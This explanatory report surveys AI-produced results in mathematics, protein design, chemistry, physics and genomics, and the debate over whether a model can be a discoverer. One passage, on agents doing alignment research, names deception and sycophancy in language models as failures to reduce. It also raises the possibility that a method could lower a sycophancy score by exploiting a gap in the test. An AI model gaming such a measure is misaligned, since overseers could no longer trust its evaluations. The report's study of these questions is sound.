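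The improvement is tiny. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the time for the new transform as n times (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a million values, that exponent alone would save less than a trillionth of the work. Buterin classes most of the recent AI-generated algorithms as "galactic", meaning that they win only on inputs far too large to occur in practice. Running such an algorithm therefore can't demonstrate its advantage, so the claim depends on the proof. Some of OpenAI's October papers had Lean proofs, but others had only text for experts to read. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

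On 24 November OpenAI went much further with the Fourier transform. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the result is about linear circuits, a standard model in which each step forms a weighted sum of two available values. OpenAI proved that the minimum number of steps is about n times the square root of log n. For a million values, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, but constant factors could cancel the saving in practice.

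One half of this result is a construction, and a system like AlphaEvolve might in principle find constructions by trial and error. The other half is that no linear circuit can do significantly better. Establishing that takes a proof, because there are infinitely many circuits to rule out. OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, and Maier reports that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked it. The limit applies only to linear circuits, so it doesn't rule out a faster method of another kind.

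### Two searches involving elliptic curves

Computers can also check some claims about history. Much of the encryption that protects web browsing uses elliptic curves, which have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. A US standard adopted in 2000 derives the constants for its curves from starting numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected it had tried many seeds until one gave a curve that only the agency could break.

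In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the source of the seeds in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from a computer's clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. A programmer can check this by rerunning the generator and comparing its output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so an accidental match is practically impossible. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

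Claude contributed a better hypothesis. Human searchers could have checked a correct guess just as easily, but they had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so they were testing the wrong candidates.

On 19 November 2026, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, described a race to find elliptic curves of high rank. Some curves have infinitely many solutions in fractions, and the rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate them all. You can prove that a curve has rank at least 32 by giving 32 independent solutions, which a computer can check. The record had been 29 since 2024. In August, Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31, and others have since found three of rank at least 32. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part, estimates that he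 and others have examined about 10 billion billion curves.

All the record curves came from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies devised in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding more curves will settle the question only if ranks are unlimited and someone discovers a way to keep producing higher ones. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks progress needs a "genuine new idea". His collaborator Lewis Combes sees no hint that any person or computer has one. This is good evidence that faster searching can raise a record without answering the underlying question, but weaker evidence that models lack new ideas in general, since the Riemann proof appeared the next day.

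### Problems still open

Even experts found the Riemann proof hard to predict. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, would be solved by the end of 2026.

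In late November, Yam News reported that several of the seven were still open, including the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, P versus NP, and half of the Yang–Mills problem in physics. OpenAI had published partial results on the first two.

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, which would mean that a good verifier doesn't always make the search easy. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). P versus NP itself remains unsolved.

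Mathlib lacks some of the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture. Buzzard found that a proposed formal statement relied on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. If those lines contain an error, a valid proof could establish the wrong statement, so people will have to check them before they can rely on Lean to verify a proof of the conjecture.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

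In September 2026, before OpenAI's October release and the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but they objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They said this harms mathematics because the real goal is understanding, and solving problems is only a proxy for it.

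Famous problems used to be a good proxy because people could solve them only by developing new ideas, which others could then use. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. If a machine can find a proof that nobody understands, a solved problem no longer shows that mathematicians have learned new ideas.

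The Riemann proof fits this description so far. Williams thinks it is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) that he would probably accept a proof that passed the computer's check, but that he did not understand this one yet. Rubinstein, with help from several AI models, has written a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, but the guide still relies on thirteen assumptions that it does not prove.

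OpenAI's results raise the same problem on a larger scale. Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, wrote the day after the October release that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. One proof solved a problem that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent her career on, but she found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. OpenAI may also have missed one of its own results. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that a November paper on multiplying matrices also solved an old problem about how hard it is to tell whether a list contains duplicates, and that two outside mathematicians had to point this out.

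But a proof can be valuable before anyone understands it. Hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a proof would let mathematicians rely on those consequences. Hales values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, and a formal proof provides both. The curve seeds are an even clearer exception to the medallists' argument, because people wanted to know where the numbers came from and learned that from the answer.

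Understanding a proof may also just take longer than producing one. Sernau's group shortened the Riemann proof within a week, and by early December Buterin was explaining the multiplication algorithm on his blog. When Moshkovitz couldn't find a key claim in the paper on her problem, OpenAI's Astra assembled it from passages scattered through the text. The same models that produce unreadable proofs can help people read them, but companies have more incentive to announce new famous results than to explain earlier ones. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar worry about calls to translate all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible, arguing that doing so would more likely cause lasting damage than merely waste resources.

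The medallists' objection is therefore a strong criticism of how companies choose and present problems, but it doesn't count against the models' ability to solve them. How much the objection matters in the long run depends partly on whether humans themselves need to understand the mathematics. Aaronson expects the ideas in the October papers to lead to practical uses once mathematicians have absorbed them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but accepts that someone could be content to leave the understanding, as well as the solving, to AI models.

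## Experimental science, where each test is slow or costly

Every laboratory test uses materials, money and staff time, and the result may take weeks. A model can't simply make hundreds of attempts and keep whatever passes, as it can with Lean.

When tests are scarce, the quality of each proposal matters more than the number of proposals. If a laboratory can run only 30 tests and each candidate has a 1% chance of working, there is a 74% chance that all 30 will fail. If each candidate has a 25% chance of working, the chance that all 30 will fail is less than 1 in 5,000.

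Laboratory tests also give wrong results. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and that a test detects 90% of those but also gives a positive result for 5% of the others. The test will pick out nine drugs that work and about 50 that don't. Repeating it on those 59 would leave about eight that work and two or three that don't, provided the errors are random. If the false positives have a common cause, such as a protein that sticks to almost anything, they will mostly test positive again.

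Delay also makes it harder for a model to learn from each experiment. A model that gets a result in seconds can use it in the next attempt. If results take six weeks, the model has to commit to a whole batch of experiments at once, and one mistaken assumption can spoil them all.

### Where errors enter

Errors can enter at any point in the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revised belief. The hypothesis may rest on a mistaken fact. The experiment may fail to test it, for instance because a protein has clumped together in the tube. Someone may misread the measurements, or read them correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. Lean's error message shows where a proof failed, but a negative result in the laboratory may mean that the hypothesis is false or that the experiment didn't work.

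Anthropic's post *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) includes a small example of misreading. Chemists use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to confirm that they have made the molecule they intended. NMR produces a spectrum in which each peak comes from a hydrogen atom, or a group of equivalent ones, and the peak's position depends on what the hydrogen is attached to. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 5 the raw files for a routine sample from a contract laboratory. Claude found 18 peaks and flagged four broad ones as hydrogens probably attached to nitrogen or oxygen. It then proposed the standard check of adding heavy water, which replaces such hydrogens so that their peaks shrink or vanish.

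The laboratory had already run that check. When Claude received the data, it first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then reviewed its work and found that only two had. Its corrected conclusion matched the laboratory's.

Some steps in a slow experiment can be checked quickly. The same sample had gone through a second instrument, which measures purity and molecular mass and saves its data in an undocumented format. Claude worked out how to decode the file and confirmed the decoding by reproducing the totals the instrument had recorded for all 2,664 scans. It put the sample's purity at 96.4%, close to the 96.33% the laboratory had reported. Anthropic tested only one sample this way, so the result shows that a model can do this work but not how often it would make mistakes.

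### Questions from real projects

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models on many more of these steps in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*. They built their benchmark, the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, from research projects that mattered to specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The specialists divided the projects into 43 kinds of task, such as predicting the product of a reaction, and assembled 1,125 questions about them. A panel had to agree that each question was valid and its answer correct.

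The best scores were 0.71 in biology, 0.60 in chemistry, 0.75 in materials science and 0.60 in physics, where 1 means every answer was right. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had two of those scores, reached 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, the test of scientific reasoning that Artificial Analysis has since dropped.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. On retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to simpler ones that a chemist could make it from, GPT-5 scored 0.85, or about 41 of 48 questions correct. It scored only 0.23, or about seven of 31, on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum. A chemist who relied on GPT-5's average for chemistry would have underestimated it on retrosynthesis and greatly overestimated it on spectra. Claude's work on the contract laboratory's sample doesn't show that newer models have closed this gap, because processing a spectrum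 is easier than deducing an unknown structure from one.

Reasoning before answering helped on some tasks. One task was to judge whether a molecule satisfies Lipinski's rule of five, a guideline for predicting whether a drug will work when swallowed. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got all 20 questions right, while a similar model without the reasoning step got 13. But raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high made almost no difference outside chemistry.

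Models from different companies also tended to make the same mistakes. On four of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a kind of porous crystal, the leading models from four companies all made the same mistake. When models' errors have a common source, possibly similar training text, their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. A laboratory that can run only a few tests could therefore be misled if it asked several models and trusted the majority.

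### From single questions to whole projects

The second level of the evaluation tested models on eight complete projects. In each, a model proposed candidates, a simulator or other program returned a result, and a selection rule kept the promising ones for the next round. The model then had to use the results to propose better candidates.

In one project, models searched 1.37 million compounds, each with a metal atom at its centre, for those with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field shifts a molecule's electrons. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the best compound within 100 suggestions, although no model had done well on the questions about such compounds. Song and colleagues conclude that a model can make discoveries without precise knowledge of how structure determines a property, as long as it can tell which direction leads to improvement.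 The simulator probably made this possible by correcting wrong guesses after every round.

In retrosynthesis, models that had answered the questions well struggled to plan complete routes, and they did worse than older software built for the purpose. The best of them was GPT-4o, which was already an old model. One reason to expect difficulty is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a six-step route without a mistake only 38% of the time. Song's group also found that several newer models often wrote chemically invalid molecules.

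So scores on single questions only partly predicted how well a model would run a project. This finding may outlast the scores, because all the models in the study are now more than a year old. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a July benchmark of 15 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. The benchmark grades only the final answer to each question, so a high score would not settle how well a model can run a project.

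The eight projects also left out the main difficulty of laboratory work. Programs supplied all the results, so no model had to wait weeks for an answer or decide whether an experiment had gone wrong.

### Designing proteins for a real laboratory

Anthropic's protein work did include laboratory tests. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by attaching to a target and blocking or activating it, so designing a binder is a common early step in developing a drug. Specialists have traditionally needed weeks or months to design binders for each target.

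Anthropic chose targets that researchers often use to compare design methods, plus two newer proteins from recent competitions. It asked two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, to design 30 binders per target in each run. The models had internet access, a collection of papers and a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to design proteins. Once the runs had started, staff approved access requests and kept the infrastructure working, but gave no scientific advice.

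To model the molecules, Claude ran three types of publicly available programs that protein designers already use. Structure-design models generate a shape that might fit the target. Sequence-design models produce a chain of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into that shape. Co-folding models then predict the structure of the new protein and the target together. Claude decided where on the target the binder should attach, combined the programs, improved the designs over several rounds and picked which ones to test.

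Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets.

| Model and set-up | Time limit | Limit on GPU hours | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, many targets in one session | 48 hours | 12,500 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, many targets in one session | 48 hours | 12,500 | 26.7% |
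| Mythos Preview, a separate run for each target | 24 hours per target | 2,500 per target | 35.1% |

The higher rate in the last row doesn't prove that concentrating on one target helps. Across 15 targets, the single-target runs could use up to 37,500 GPU hours, three times the limit for a multi-target session. They also included the two newer proteins, which the multi-target sessions left out.

Anthropic compares these figures with a typical hit rate of 10% to 15%, which it calculated from a public database of protein designs. Those designs came from many groups working on different targets, so this is only a rough comparison. A competition that Adaptyv Bio held for a protein called RBX1 offers a better comparison. Mythos Preview's success rate on RBX1 was 40%, compared with 3.7% for the competition's entries, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning entry. Claude had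 the advantage of starting after the competition was over, though Anthropic required it to check that its designs were original.

For at least six targets, some designs bound tightly enough to meet Anthropic's threshold for high affinity, a dissociation constant of 10 nanomolar. The dissociation constant is the concentration of binder at which half of the target's binding sites are occupied, so a lower value means tighter binding. For at least four targets, the best design bound at least as tightly as any previously reported binder.

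None of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein was a confirmed success, although one gave a weak signal that appeared again when the laboratory repeated the test. This bacterial protein has a smooth surface that gives a binder little to hold on to. A sixteenth target, a form of a protein called GDF-8, clumped together and stuck to other things, so the experiment could not show whether the designs were good, and Anthropic left out the results.

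Some of the differences are hard to interpret because the numbers are small. Opus 4.8 designed working binders for TNFα, an inflammation protein on which several expert groups have failed, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview designed none. Anthropic doesn't know why. Opus had a separate run on TNFα in addition to its session on many targets, and either model might do better or worse if Anthropic repeated the experiment.

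These results are good evidence that a model can do a specialist's job of running design software. It is less clear how much Claude's own decisions contributed, because Anthropic did not compare Claude with a simple script running the same programs. The results also don't test whether Claude can learn from experiments, because it revised its designs using the programs' predictions and the laboratory results arrived only after it had finished. The predictions were a fast but unreliable verifier, since about 73% of the designs Claude selected with their help did not bind.

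A working binder also needs much more work before it could become a drug. Anthropic notes that small binders like these are not a standard type of medicine, and that even for standard types, finding a tight binder is only the first step in developing a drug.

### Research done entirely on computers

In research on AI itself, an agent can change how a model is trained, run the training, measure the effect and try again, without needing a wet laboratory or waiting for samples. Experiments still take computing time and their results still vary by chance, but the agent can usually run more of them than it could in a laboratory science.

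In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported on agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

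*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* is limited to failures that people had already defined and decided how to measure, so the agents had a score to improve. A lower score for sycophancy is useful evidence, but a method could also lower the score by exploiting a gap in the test. Agents trying to discover a kind of failure that nobody has thought to measure would have no score to guide them.

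The research organisation Epoch AI has tested models on work that is harder to score. In February 2026 one of its senior researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. He predicted this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch later collected a wider set of tasks from its regular work, including planning research projects, drafting short research articles and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that staff mark the results by the standards they apply to human work. Models have to find the relevant context and use tools, as an employee would.

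In October, Epoch gave 11 of these tasks to six models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% of the available marks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) concluded that AI could "not yet" automate Epoch. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new round with six models, including those two. None met Epoch's standard for employees.

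Going from failing every task to earning about two-thirds of the marks in eight months is fast progress, though the tasks and marking changed in between. But partial marks can overstate how useful the work is. If an article has good charts and a wrong central claim, someone still has to find the error and may have to redo the analysis. Epoch's test also covers more than research, so a model that is good at research could lose marks for a poor graphic.

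METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in 2026 that agents had worse judgement than experts but excelled where progress was easy to verify. That pattern fits both of the other results. An agent that chooses a poor training method can see the bad score and try something else, so its poor judgement wastes only some computing time. Nobody can score a research plan that quickly, so the writer has to judge its quality before anyone carries it out. The three studies used different tasks, so their agreement is only suggestive.

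Judgement matters even more when experiments are expensive. If only 30 tests can be run, choosing them badly does much more harm than it would in a search that can run thousands. Better simulators and laboratory robots would help models here even if the models' judgement stayed the same, because each mistake would waste less time and money.

### A definition of the Standard Model

Theoretical physics falls between mathematics and the laboratory. A computer can check whether a conclusion follows from a set of definitions, but people still have to judge whether those definitions capture the physics. A result from October 2026 shows how passing one of these checks can leave the other unsettled. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) proposed a way to define the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and three of the four fundamental forces, without treating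 the forces as small corrections. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, described his work with GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, published on 15 November.

Physicists can often calculate what particles do by starting with particles that don't interact and adding corrections. This method fails when the interactions are strong. Most of a proton's mass, for example, comes from the motion and interactions of the quarks and gluons inside it. For such problems, physicists calculate on a grid of points, called a lattice, instead of in continuous space and time.

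The weak force is hard to put on a lattice because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. If the lattice points are a distance a apart, the momentum p in a particle's equation becomes sin(ap)/a. For small p this is almost equal to p, as it should be. But the sine is zero at p = π/a as well as at p = 0, so the equation describes an extra particle with the wrong handedness. A method called overlap fermions removes the extra particle, but it leaves a phase (an angle) undetermined for each arrangement of the force fields. Physicists have to choose all these phases consistently. Martin Lüscher had shown how to do this for simpler theories, but the problem remained unsolved in the full Standard Model for more than 25 years.

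Craig's strategy was to compare the lattice with finer and finer ones. When the force fields change gradually and then return to where they started, the particles' quantum state can pick up a phase, represented by a number φ₀ on the original lattice, φ₁ on the next finer one, and so on. Comparing neighbouring lattices gives the ratios φ₀/φ₁, φ₁/φ₂, ..., φₙ₋₁/φₙ, whose product is φ₀/φₙ because the intermediate terms cancel. If φₙ approaches 1 as the lattices become finer, the product approaches φ₀, the phase needed for the original lattice. The hard part was to prove that φₙ always approaches 1 and that the product converges.

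Craig had the strategy but could not prove it worked in all the cases he needed. According to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), he credits Astra with finding the right way to carry the force fields onto finer lattices, showing that the comparisons converge, and leading the detailed proof. In the paper, he says the proof went through several rounds of revision with Astra and outside experts.

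Lean accepted a formal version of the mathematics, which had no unproved steps and used only Lean's standard axioms. However, AI agents separately reviewed whether the formal statements and assumptions matched the intended mathematics. This makes the check weaker than the one on the Riemann proof, whose formal statement human experts had vetted.

Craig warns that much more can go wrong in physics than a faulty deduction. He and his colleagues therefore proposed further tests, which Astra carried out. One was a similar construction in two dimensions, where they could compare some results with direct calculations. Craig also reports a second construction that works in the opposite order and gives an equivalent answer. Three specialists in lattice theory, Maarten Golterman, Andreas Kronfeld and Yigal Shamir, reviewed the proof and asked questions about it.

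The strongest outside support comes from Edward Witten, one of the best-known theoretical physicists. In *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026), Witten writes that Craig "overcame the difficulties" and presents a variant that reaches the same goal by a different method. Another physicist, Hsu, independently proposed the same variant, which keeps the force fields on a lattice but fills in the space between the points and places the particles in that continuous space. Witten's support makes it more credible that such a definition is possible, but it doesn't confirm every step of Craig's proof.

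Nobody has yet shown that Craig's construction has all the properties physicists want. He is still working on reflection positivity, a condition that helps ensure that a lattice theory corresponds to a sensible quantum theory. Another open question is whether the interacting theory stays well defined as the spacing between lattice points shrinks to zero. Craig is optimistic that OpenAI's recent proof that Yang–Mills theory exists will help with that.

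Physicists also can't yet use the construction for realistic simulations. Lattice calculations usually rely on Monte Carlo methods, which sample arrangements of the fields at random, with probabilities set by their weights in the theory. Witten explains that this doesn't work for his variant because the weights are not always positive, as probabilities have to be. A computer could do the calculation in principle, but physicists would need a better method before they could compare the results with experiments.

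## What makes a finding the model's own discovery

Craig supplied the strategy for his lattice proof and explained which parts GPT-6 Astra had worked out. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) made a bolder claim, that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a group of genes in viruses, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The claim drew two objections within days, either of which could be right without the other. A biologist in Copenhagen said that his team had already found the same thing, and other biologists said that it was not yet a discovery.

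### From 200,000 enzymes to one row of repeats

The viruses are phages, which infect bacteria, and the enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use reverse transcriptases to defend themselves against phages, and biologists use these enzymes as laboratory tools.

Biologists usually search a large DNA database with software that collects relatives of a known gene and sorts them by features chosen in advance. Such software misses anything unusual outside those features, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the preprint describing Anthropic's work. A human expert might notice it, but nobody can read billions of sequences. The team wanted to know whether a language model could do some of this reading.

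Anthropic's scientists wrote a single brief asking for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 then split the work into tasks and added new ones as they went. One agent planned and carried out each task, and a second reviewed it. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 sessions. The agents gathered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) gives rounder figures, including 20 reports.

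During a side investigation, an agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual reverse transcriptase when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", meaning that it had picked out the pattern from the letters of the sequence without first running a program to look for repeats. The agent then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. According to Yoon and colleagues, the agent noticed the pattern because of specific signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA.

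Anthropic named the find ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It has three parts: the gene for the reverse transcriptase enzyme, a second gene beside it whose function is unknown, and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a DNA unit about 200 nucleotides (letters) long. The enzyme itself was already known from studies of jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes.

The array makes ART resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, a bacterium stores fragments of viral DNA between identical repeats and copies them into short RNAs. Each RNA guides a cutting enzyme to DNA that matches it, so changing the RNA changes the target. If the RNAs from an ART array guide its enzyme in a similar way, biologists might be able to redirect that enzyme too. Anthropic says that only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and that all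 of them can be programmed for tasks such as cutting, copying or pasting DNA.

### What the laboratory work showed

After the search, human scientists tested the array in Anthropic's laboratory and found that it produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Recul concludes that the repeats must have a function. The amount of RNA makes that likely but doesn't prove it, because cells also make some RNA that has no known function.

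The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. Nobody knows what the partner gene does, and there is no evidence that ART edits genes. Even calling it a "system" assumes that the three parts work together. Neighbouring genes in bacteria and phages often do, so the idea is worth testing, but it still needs an experiment.

Work on another reverse transcriptase gives an idea of what evidence is missing for ART. *Recent Advances in the Molecular Mechanisms of Bacterial Anti‐Phage Defence Systems* describes how Tang and colleagues worked out the mechanism of DRT2, a system that *Klebsiella* bacteria use against phages. They pulled the enzyme out of cells and sequenced the RNA and DNA attached to it, which both matched a stretch of the genome next to the enzyme's gene. When phages infected the cells, the amount of this DNA rose sharply. Mutations in four folded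 regions of the RNA destroyed the defence. The group also found that when the enzyme reaches the end of its RNA template, it jumps back to the start, producing one long chain of DNA repeats. The chain leads to an "endless" protein that makes the cell dormant. Anthropic has yet to show that ART's enzyme acts on the array's RNAs, which is roughly where Tang's group began.

### The priority dispute

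Mario Rodríguez Mestre used Claude extensively while finishing a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, and kept drafts of his dissertation and unpublished analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's new finding matched their work. In a CNN interview that Recul quotes, he called it "essentially the same finding" rather than a case of two groups studying similar proteins.

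Claude may have learned the pattern from Mestre's conversations with it. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Mestre wondered about this and has stopped using Claude even though Anthropic denies it. He does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and says he can't demonstrate that it did. He finds it more plausible that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

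Outsiders can't yet tell whether his finding is the same, because his work is unpublished. Dated drafts could show what he knew and when, but only Anthropic's records could show whether any of it reached the model.

Other biologists doubted that the finding was much of a discovery. One argued in a viral post, endorsed by the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. On this view, the discovery comes when somebody works out what the cluster does. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin described such AI systems as good at "grunt work" under expert direction, and noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, was more favourable, calling the work "genuinely intriguing" and worthy of further study.

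The history of CRISPR supports both sides. In 1987 Japanese researchers reported odd repeats in the DNA of the bacterium *E. coli* and could not say what they were for. Experiments published in 2007 showed that CRISPR protects bacteria from phages, and biologists turned it into a programmable cutting tool in 2012. An unexplained row of repeats can therefore be the start of something very important, but it took 20 years of other people's work to find out that this one was, and biologists have found plenty of odd sequences that never led anywhere.

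### What philosophers have asked of a discoverer

Some philosophers would not credit Claude with a discovery even if ART turned out to be new and important, because they think a discoverer needs certain abilities. Four that come up often are competence in the field, reflection on what one has found, imagination, and a model of the world for predicting what will happen.

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gives the best-known argument for the last of these. Kuhn held that a discovery begins when someone notices that nature has violated expectations. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays after he saw a screen glow when it should have stayed dark. Another investigator had seen the same glow earlier but did not discover X-rays, because he did not recognise that anything was wrong.

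Kuhn argued that discovery requires reflection as well as observation, because it involves recognising both that something exists and what it is. This can take years and several people. Joseph Priestley collected oxygen in 1774 but took it to be ordinary air with something removed, and Antoine Lavoisier later recognised it as a distinct gas. By Kuhn's standard, the discovery of ART is incomplete regardless of who saw it first, because no one has yet established what it is.

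The case for imagination goes back at least to William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher who argued that scientists have to supply the ideas that organise the facts. Johannes Kepler, for example, had to think of an ellipse before he could see that the recorded positions of Mars fitted one. More recently, the philosopher Berys Gaut has argued that a creative act requires some understanding and an ability to evaluate the result, which he thinks rules out merely mechanical search. He is writing about creativity in general, but his argument would also count against crediting a program with a discovery it made by brute force.

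The opposing view is that human scientists use these abilities to make discoveries, but discovery itself doesn't require them. Herbert Simon and his colleagues defended a version of this view in the 1980s with a program called BACON, which looked for laws in tables of numbers. Its two main rules were to consider the ratio of two quantities if they rise together, and their product if one rises while the other falls. The table shows how these rules lead to Kepler's third law, where D is a planet's distance from the Sun and P is the time it takes to orbit, both measured relative to the Earth's.

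| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

The program BACON starts with each planet's distance from the sun (D) and orbital period (P). D and P rise together, so it tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. BACON uses no information about what a planet is, and nothing in the procedure looks like imagination.

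Critics replied that people had done the hard part by giving BACON the right two columns of clean numbers. Kepler had to work out which quantities might be related, and he spent years on relationships that turned out to be useless. This is a good objection to giving BACON as much credit as Kepler, but it doesn't show that finding a law requires imagination once the right data are available.

In *Decentring the Discoverer* (2022), Elinor Clark and Donal Khosrowi drew the more radical conclusion that philosophers should stop looking for the one agent responsible for a discovery and treat discovery as a set of contributions of differing importance. Human science often works this way too, as the oxygen case suggests. On their view, Claude could have made an important contribution to finding ART without being its discoverer.

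Competence is harder to drop from the list than the other abilities. A program that printed random sentences would eventually print a true and important one, but it would not have discovered anything, because somebody else would have to pick that sentence out. Alexander Fleming had not planned or imagined the mould that contaminated one of his plates in 1928, but he knew enough about bacteria to see that their absence around the mould was odd, and that led to penicillin. Discovery therefore seems to require the ability to recognise a find, while imagination is one of several ways to reach one.

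The agent that reported ART showed this kind of competence. It stopped at an unusual stretch of DNA, checked whether the pattern was already known and judged that people should see it. It needed some expectation of what normally lies beside a reverse transcriptase to find the repeats unusual, though this may be much narrower than a biologist's understanding of a living cell. The agent showed less sign of imagination, since CRISPR already provided the comparison. None of this settles whether the agents were pursuing a goal.

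### Testing the case against four conditions

A finding counts as a model's own discovery if it is new, it is true, people recognise it as significant, and the credit belongs to the system and not to its users. A finding can meet any three of these conditions without meeting the fourth. A new, correct proof of a lemma that nobody cares about is not significant. If a model worked out Pythagoras's theorem unaided, it would deserve the credit, and the result would be true and significant but not new. The Riemann proof easily meets the first three conditions, but Alpöge shares the credit.

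#### Novelty

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. ART's enzyme is new in neither sense, since earlier studies had identified it. Anthropic claims only that Claude appears to be the first to notice the array and the partner gene. If Mestre is right, even these were new only to the published literature. Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, so he might not get formal credit for his drafts, but they would show that Claude was not the first to notice the array and the gene.

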